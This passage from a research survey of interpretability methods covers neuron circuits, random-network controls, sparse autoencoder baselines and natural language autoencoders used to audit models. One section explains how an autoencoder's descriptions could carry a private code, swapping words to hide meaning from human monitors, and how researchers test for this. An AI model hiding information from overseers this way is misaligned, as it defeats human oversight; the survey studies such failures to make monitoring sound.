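They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs by fixing every neuron outside it at its average activation. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

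If the margin in favor of "are" is 4 points in the full model, 0 in the fully ablated model and 3.6 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness applies the same formula after ablating only the circuit, and should be close to 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, with the same neuron at two token positions counted as two. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller.

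According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons favoured SAEs for two reasons. Researchers had used the MLP layer's outputs, which mix all its neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations, and circuits made from the outputs were about 100 times larger. They had also estimated each unit's importance with a noisier method. Neurons also have the advantage of capturing the whole activation, some of which an SAE always leaves unexplained.

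The figures of 200 and 286,000 neurons are compatible because the tests differ. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons have to preserve only the choice between two forms of a verb, with everything else held at average values. The 286,000 Gemma neurons have to preserve the whole prediction on ordinary text, with everything else set to zero. Arora and colleagues also studied a task closer to concept recovery, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. The model first has to work out the state, and they found small sets of neurons that represented this step and showed that changing them changed the answer.

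### Neurons and the residual stream

Even if neurons were readable, dictionaries would still be needed in some places. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition in both would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. The residual stream also needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons all add to a stream of 4,096 numbers. As further evidence, Linsefors cites a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which yielded fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

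If this is right, the two sides have partly been describing different parts of the network. Many of the SAEs discussed earlier were trained on the residual stream or on final embeddings, where individual coordinates have no special status. The new results give no reason to label those coordinates.

Results from image models also differ. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than neurons did. AlexNet's early architecture may explain this result. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. If so, how well neurons serve as components depends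 on the network, and an investigator has to check each network.

### The access these tests need

An investigator who can read the neurons' activations and choose the texts can write descriptions and check them by detection, as in the 95% test. Reading the residual stream alone is not enough, because it contains only the sum of what the neurons add. In a mixture-of-experts model, the investigator also gets no activations from experts that the router didn't choose.

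The sparsity and simulation tests require changing activations during a run and observing the probabilities of the output tokens. Reading what a neuron adds requires the layer's output weights. Calculating a J-lens requires gradients through all the later layers, but after that, each reading requires only the stored table, the final rescaling and the output weights. Circuit tracing also requires gradients. Outsiders can do all of this with open models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but as testingthewaters points out, they cannot know whether the findings hold for the leading laboratories' unpublished architectures.

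## Control experiments and the removal of spurious components

Neurons are part of the network, but investigators construct probe directions and latents from its activations, so some of these may reflect the method more than the network. A control experiment tests for this by applying the same method to a case with nothing to find, such as a network with random weights. If the method still returns readable components and good scores, similar results from a trained network are weak evidence that the method has recovered anything.

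### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. They tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has this problem and others that are harder to fix. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a random-weight copy of BERT, an older language model from Google. They looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive, and deliberately made no correction. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a linear probe did better than guessing.

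A correction for multiple tests should remove correlations that arise by chance, but a probe's success on a random network isn't just luck. A random network gives each word its own vector, and its random layers mix these vectors without erasing every trace of which words were present. A probe can therefore detect sentiment, even though the network has learned nothing about it, by giving positive weight to traces of "wonderful" and negative weight to traces of "awful".

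Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a method's score on the trained network, T, with its scores on B randomised networks, T₁ to T_B:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05.

The researchers compared trained networks with 100 random networks on each of three probing tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer significantly beat the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers significantly beat them. In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. For this task, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone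 explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and probes on the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

The comparison measures what training added to information already in the input, so these results don't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Someone who only needs a detector can ignore the comparison, because a probe that relies on traces of words may still detect sentiment well. But it matters to anyone who claims that the network has learned to represent sentiment as a concept.

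The right control depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe could score by chance, much as control tasks show how well it could score by memorising words. Randomising one block of layers shows how much of a score depends on that block. Rotating the activations tests whether neurons match concepts better than other directions do, but it can't serve as a control for a linear probe, because the probe's accuracy hardly changes under rotation. Shuffling and rotation require only stored activations. Building a random copy of the network requires knowing its architecture, and randomising only part of the network also requires the trained weights.

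### Readable latents in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. Some versions had entirely random weights, and one kept the trained token vectors. In a further control, they kept the trained model but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

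A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test that uses highlighted words. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

The noise control suggests that the readable latents arise because a random network still gives a word a similar vector each time it occurs, and an SAE can assign a latent to that vector. The label "the word *river*" may then be accurate, but it doesn't show that training taught the network a concept of rivers. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs.

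They also measured how many tokens activate a latent, using the entropy H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t, where p_t is token t's share of the latent's total activation. A latent that fires on only one token has entropy 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has entropy 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. It tended to be lower in the random networks and didn't rise in the same way. Entropy is useful for comparing whole SAEs but is a poor test of a single latent, because a latent for one particular word may be useful to a trained network. High entropy doesn't prove abstraction either, since the noise control also had high entropy.

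Random networks do much worse in some other settings. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Words already carry meaning, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces. A network that merely preserves its input is therefore less likely to have a direction for such a concept.

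### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their first baseline, the frozen decoder, fixes each latent's direction at random and trains the encoder to determine when the latent fires. In the frozen encoder, fixed random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the latent's threshold and direction. The soft-frozen decoder allows training to change each direction but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above.

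The researchers compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several measures. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. For sparse probing, they selected the latent that best separated texts with and without a concept and trained a probe on that latent alone. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both tests. For causal editing, they replaced some of a prompt's latent activations with those from another prompt, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

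In the headline comparisons, the baselines score close to trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the sparse probing and causal editing scores come from different baselines, as these results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B show.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
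|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs were better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, and significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three training runs per SAE.

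A score of 0.72 on sparse probing is poor evidence that an SAE has recovered the network's concepts when a dictionary of random directions gets 0.69. The size of the dictionary helps explain the random baseline's high score. The test picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and among so many, some will correlate with the concept by chance. Causal editing also involves selection, because it uses a trained mask to determine which latents to change. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data and report the SAE's margin over them on each score.

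The baselines learn a good deal, so these results don't show that trained latents are no better than random ones. The frozen-decoder baseline learns when each latent fires, which is what a label describes. The frozen-encoder baseline is a stricter control for labels, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder also leaves its latents enough freedom to move partway toward a concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any random starting point, but a latent can be useful without matching the concept exactly. If a latent starts in direction r, and a concept's direction f is perpendicular to r, the latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6f. Its similarity to the concept is then 0.6, whereas random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have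 a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to the concept to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These scores therefore depend only weakly on how closely the latents' directions match real concepts.

### Repeating the training with a new seed

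If a latent reflects the network, it should reappear when someone trains the SAE again. The simplest test changes only the seed, the number that determines the SAE's random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize their similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with only 30% in SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

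Larger SAEs agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents, to estimate how often each latent reappears. For each latent in one run, they measured the share of the other 95 runs that had a latent with a similar direction. The average was about 0.75, higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, perhaps partly because these SAEs were smaller. Most latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

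The unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. This fits the prediction that common concepts are easier to recover. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Switching off a group of stable latents harmed the model's predictions more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

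However, the unstable latents together occupied much the same part of activation space in each run, even though their individual directions changed, so they weren't random noise. Suppose one SAE has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another covers the same space with a different set that includes (1, 1, 1)/√3. That latent has a similarity of only 0.58 to each of the first three, so it counts as unmatched despite the shared space. In such cases, the investigator can trust the group more than the label on any one latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) argues for comparing groups of latents and whole dictionaries as well as individual latents.

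Recurrence across runs also doesn't prove that a latent is real. In the artificial data of Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs usually predicted recovery, but some runs agreed on wrong answers. An SAE trained on a random network would probably find many of the same single-word latents if it were retrained with a new seed.

The runs must also start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that directions stay close to their starting points early in training, so SAEs with a shared seed may agree partly because they started in the same place.

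### Changing the size of the dictionary or the amount of data

A latent that appears only in a larger SAE may represent a concept that the smaller one had no room for, or it may combine concepts that the smaller one kept separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by "stitching", adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies missing information. If it gets worse, the latent usually duplicates information already in the smaller SAE, so that information enters the reconstruction twice. The paper reports both kinds of latent in experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B.

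The second kind arises because the sparsity rule favours having few active latents, and an SAE can activate fewer by combining concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one has to be active. "Blue square" is an accurate label for that latent, but the network may represent only "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the latents' directions and found that it split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

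Requiring latents to recur in a smaller SAE would remove such combinations, but also any rare concept the smaller SAE had missed. Requiring them to recur in a larger SAE would remove fewer rare concepts, since *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that common concepts persist as dictionaries grow.

The amount of training data also has a large effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference at 5 million vectors, and 29% did at 50 million. Reconstruction and probing scores barely changed. An investigator with little data could therefore have an SAE that seems fully trained by these scores, but whose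 latents would nearly all change with more data. The 29% is harder to interpret because two SAEs trained on all 500 million vectors may also differ in many latents.

### A procedure for pruning

These controls suggest a procedure for removing spurious components. It starts with the checks that require the least access.

| Step | Removes | May also remove | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop dead, duplicate and always-active latents | Latents that never fire, copies, and latents that fire too often to label | Concepts missing from the sample, closely related concepts, signals such as position in a sentence | Activations on many inputs |
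| Require a better score than a random control | Components that would score as well by chance | Rare concepts, and concepts already evident from single words | Stored activations, or the architecture for a random network |
| Require recurrence across runs | Accidents of one training run | Rare concepts, and concepts that share a subspace | Stored activations and enough computing power to train several SAEs |
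| Test the label on fresh inputs | Labels that fit only the original examples | Real concepts with bad labels | New inputs and their activations |
| Require an effect under ablation or steering | Components that the network does not use | Concepts with a backup, or with effects only on other tasks | Ability to change activations and observe outputs |

Each step raises recovery precision if it removes a larger share of the spurious components than of the real ones. No step can raise recovery recall, because pruning only removes components and cannot add a concept that the method missed. If each of the five steps keeps 90% of the real components and their errors are independent, about 59% of the real components survive all five. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous concept may therefore prefer to keep doubtful components and mark which tests they failed.

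### Dead, duplicate and always-active latents

Korznikov and colleagues treat a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million tokens. By this measure, only about 0.1% of latents in their trained SAEs were dead. A latent that fires on one in a million tokens has a 5% chance of not firing in a sample of 3 million, so a smaller sample will make some live latents look dead.

Comparing latents' directions can reveal duplicates, but the result depends on the similarity threshold. When Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, they treated those with a similarity of at least 0.7 as copies. This threshold works reasonably well between runs, but within one SAE it could merge different concepts. In the earlier example of absorption, the "dog" latent pointed halfway between the network's directions for "animal" and "dog", which gave it a similarity of 0.71 to the "animal"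 latent, so a 0.7 threshold would delete one of them. It is safer to check whether two latents also fire on the same inputs before deleting either.

Dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, seem to be candidates for removal because sparse concepts should appear less often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace these latents spanned from Gemma-2-2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Dense latents therefore arise from something in the activations, though this alone doesn't show that they mean anything.

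The researchers found meanings for some of these latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token. Others, near the end of the network, make the next token more likely to begin with a particular letter. Another group is related to the model's uncertainty about the next token. Ablating some of the latents in this group changed that uncertainty much more than ablating any of 50 randomly chosen latents did.

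Another group of latents seems to change meaning from text to text. In one passage, a pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear in about 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53–80% when they came from other passages. A direction like this may track whatever the current topic is, and it would fail any test that requires one fixed label.

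Many always-active latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents to represent one line. An investigator can combine each pair into one component with positive and negative values, and describe it as a quantity instead of a yes-or-no concept. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the always-active latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. Investigators therefore have reason to set these latents aside for separate study, but not to assume that they are all meaningful.

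### Beating chance when there are thousands of candidates

A threshold that is strict enough for one component can be far too lenient for a whole dictionary. Suppose a method returns 10,000 candidates, of which 500 are real. A test that passes 5% of spurious components and 80% of real ones (a power of 80%) keeps 475 spurious components and 400 real ones, so recovery precision is only 0.46. A stricter test that passes 0.1% of spurious components and has a power of 50% keeps about 10 spurious components and 250 real ones. This raises precision to 0.96 but loses half of the real components.

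Methods for false-discovery control set the threshold according to the number of candidates. The false discovery rate is the expected share of spurious candidates among those that pass. The most common procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts m candidates by p-value, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, where q is the target rate, and keeps the first k candidates. In the example, about 875 candidates have p-values below 0.05. With q at 10%, the limit for the 875th is 0.1 × 875/10,000 = 0.00875, so a cut-off of 0.05 is too lenient. About 260 have p-values below 0.001, and the limit for the 260th is 0.0026, so that cut-off is acceptable and a little stricter than necessary.

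The procedure works only if the p-values can be small enough. In Méloux and colleagues' formula, the smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.001 requires 999 networks. Training a small probe on each is feasible, but training an SAE on each is not if every SAE takes hours. An investigator could instead pool the scores of thousands of latents from a few random networks, although latents from the same network are not independent.

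Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied false-discovery control to SAE latents with a method called knockoffs. The study used 4,096 film-review sentences with sentiment labels and the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each latent, generate an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but uses no information from the sentiment labels.
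2. Train a classifier to predict sentiment from all the latents and copies together, and calculate W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, where β_j is the classifier's weight for latent j and β̃_j is its weight for the copy.
3. Keep the latents with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold for which (1 + number with W_j ≤ −τ) / (number with W_j ≥ τ) is at most the target rate.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, its value is equally likely to be positive or negative, where negative means that its copy scored higher. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. With a target rate of 10%, the method kept 129 latents. At most 11 other latents can have had equally large negative values, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would have raised the estimate above 10%.

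Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about the task and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the other 75% is too strong. A latent that accurately detects French text would fail this test because it doesn't help predict sentiment. Two latents that carry the same information about sentiment may also both fail, because neither adds much to the other.

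The 10% is an average over many repetitions of the procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 latents are false. The 10% also depends on the quality of the copies, which the study generated from a bell-shaped distribution even though the activations of most latents are usually zero. The study also started with only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which excluded most of the rarer concepts, and these are the hardest to recover.

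Knockoffs can thus support a narrow claim, such as that these latents carry information about sentiment, for someone who has labelled texts and read-only access to one layer. They can't show that a latent matches a concept in the network that nobody has labelled.

### What a recurrence test discards

In Paulo and Belrose's results on Pythia, the share of latents removed depends on the rule for keeping them. Requiring a latent to recur in one particular second run would remove 58% of them, while requiring it to recur in at least one of eight other runs would remove about 35%.

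Some of the discarded latents have good descriptions. Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but one with no close match in a second run had a description that scored 0.87 on a detection test where guessing gives 0.5. It fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The description may well refer to a real property that the second run missed or divided differently. An investigator who wants a broad list of possible concepts should therefore combine the latents from several runs and use recurrence as a measure of confidence.

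As a compromise, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE of the original size from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. It may still lack some rare concepts, however, because a rare concept can be missing without affecting reconstruction much.

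Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effect on the output. On DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed the effect test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Fresh inputs and causal tests

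Testing labels on fresh inputs removes bad ones, but a component with a bad label may still be real. Dalal and colleagues confirmed labels for only 20 of 50 neurons, but that doesn't mean the other 30 neurons were spurious. It is better to write a new label and test it on another set of inputs before dropping a component. An accurate label doesn't show that a component is real either, since latents from random networks can also have accurate labels.

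Ablation and steering test whether a component affects what the network does. They can rule out a probe that detects information the network ignores. However, changing a network's activations nearly always changes its output somewhat, so the effect should be compared with that of a random intervention, as Sun and colleagues did with randomly chosen latents. For steering, one can add a random direction of the same length. The effect should also fit the component's label. For example, a "French" component should change the language of the output more than its subject.

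Even a specific effect is not conclusive evidence. In the frozen baselines, SAEs with near-random directions did as well as trained ones on causal editing, because the test could combine many latents to produce the intended change. Testing a single latent with a label fixed in advance reduces this problem, but a real concept is also more likely to fail such a test.

A real concept can fail an ablation test because the network has a backup. Suppose two neurons both fire on French text, and the network answers in French if at least one of them is active. Ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, so testing one neuron at a time would discard both. Ablating both together would show that the network uses them. Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination and cite research in which other parts of a language model compensated for an ablated one.

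They recommend more targeted interventions, such as replacing a component's activation with its value from another input. For example, while the network processes an English text, one could give both neurons the values they had on a French text and see whether the answer changes to French. Such tests distinguish between explanations better than plain ablation does, but incompatible explanations can still pass the same test. It is also impractical to test every group of components for hidden backups. A dictionary of 10,000 latents has about 50 million pairs, and testing them all would require a much stricter threshold to control false discoveries. Investigators therefore have to choose likely groups first, such as latents that fire on the same inputs, and may miss backups that become active only after an ablation.

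## Descriptions of whole activation vectors in plain language

Even after pruning, an investigator has a list of components and must work out from their labels what the network represented at a given moment. Two newer methods instead feed activation vectors into a language model trained to describe their contents. A description can combine concepts, as in "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English", which would otherwise take several latents and a guess about how they fit together. However, the model's fluency also lets it write plausible descriptions that the activations don't support.

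### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no labelled concepts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target, the network under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor reads only those snippets and tries to reproduce the vector. Training has four steps:

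1. Run ordinary text through the target, record activation vectors h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scale each to length 1.
2. Ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read the text before each activation and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Train the verbaliser to write these descriptions from the vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the descriptions. This is the warm start.
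3. Let the verbaliser write its own description z of each new vector, and measure the error ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce the error. Adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with low errors more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the writing style of the warm start. Then return to step 3.

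The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the average reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.15, FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

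### Why reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth

The error in step 3 measures the difference between two vectors, so a description can score well without being true or even readable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with a relabelling argument. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "dog" and "tax" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. Every reconstruction stays the same, but a person would read that a tax return is about dogs.

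Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. The warm start matters because in some early runs without it, the text degenerated into gibberish while FVE rose.

A description whose words have their ordinary meaning can still be false. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes warm-starting an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on deliberately false statements. After training, 99.3% of the NLA's claims were implausible given the text, yet its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. A few true words may have been enough for this score, since the false descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly. An NLA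 trained only on the final paragraph of each warm-start description, which concerns that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

Training does remove text that doesn't help to tell vectors apart. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps because it was the same for every vector. But a false statement can help to tell vectors apart if it varies with the vector. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also reports that the reconstruction may depend on the wording of an individual claim even when the claim is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, which is different from explaining it.

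### How many of the claims are true

For a single vector, the counterpart of recovery precision is the share of claims in its description that match something the network represents. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers check claims about the input text instead. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

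*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. The text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly mentions somebody's real name, but gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76–93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This measure is strict, because it would also count a correct claim about an unspoken plan as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

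Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the writing got worse. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

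Without such changes, two signs roughly indicate which claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. They therefore read descriptions for themes. All these checks test whether a claim is true of the text, but a network that processes a text incorrectly may represent something false about it.

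### What the descriptions leave out

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions contain enough detail to distinguish a true account of a conversation from slightly altered ones. A language model wrote a short true account and eight versions with one or two claims changed. A judge then tried to pick the true one using only the NLA's description. The description's score is the judge's improvement over its result with a description of some other conversation, divided by the largest improvement possible. If the judge gets 0.56 with the wrong description and 0.615 with the right one, the score is 0.055/0.44, or about 12%.

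That was the gain for Qwen2.5-7B. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92–100%. When the alternatives described entirely different conversations, methods that used Qwen's descriptions or activations gained 58–74%. The descriptions therefore identify the conversation much better than they convey its details.

A second test matters more, because an investigator who has the conversation doesn't need an NLA to summarise it. In this test, some prompts contained a hint, and the task was to tell whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. This is a clear failure of recall, because the verbaliser left out information that was in the vector.

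*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought*, a forum study, made models answer competition maths problems without writing any working. On the easier problems that Gemma-3-27B solved, 76% of descriptions contained at least a hint of relevant reasoning, but only 16% resembled a chain of steps. Even these steps may be made up, since a verbaliser that can guess the problem and the answer can also produce plausible working.

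Other tests show that NLAs do use information in the vector. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, another forum post, added a concept's direction to activations from neutral text. When the concept was a minor part of the vector, the NLA named it 46% of the time, and it never named it when nothing had been added. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Its activations evidently contained information that the model failed to report when asked. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so this advantage may shrink as models improve.

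### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations instead of writing an open description of them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by lightly fine-tuning a copy of the target model on about a million examples. These were questions about hidden instructions to the model (such as what tone to adopt), yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review was positive), and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

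| | Natural language autoencoder | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ordinary text, with written descriptions for the warm start | Questions with known answers, and text prediction |
| Output | An open description of one vector | An answer to a question about one or more vectors |
| Typical error | The right theme with invented names, quotations or details | A confident answer that suits the question but not the vector |

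The researchers tested oracles on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each of which hinted at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. They also taught models facts about imaginary people and showed them only a name. Oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. These facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracle couldn't have found them by reconstructing the prompt and reading the answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this shortcut makes many other oracle results hard to interpret.

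Oracles are not trained to express uncertainty, so they usually answer even when the answer is a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 percentage points. When asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can build a false answer from details in the question, whereas if an NLA's description mentions Russian, that idea did not come from a question.

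### Case studies from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The researchers counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply early and often, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

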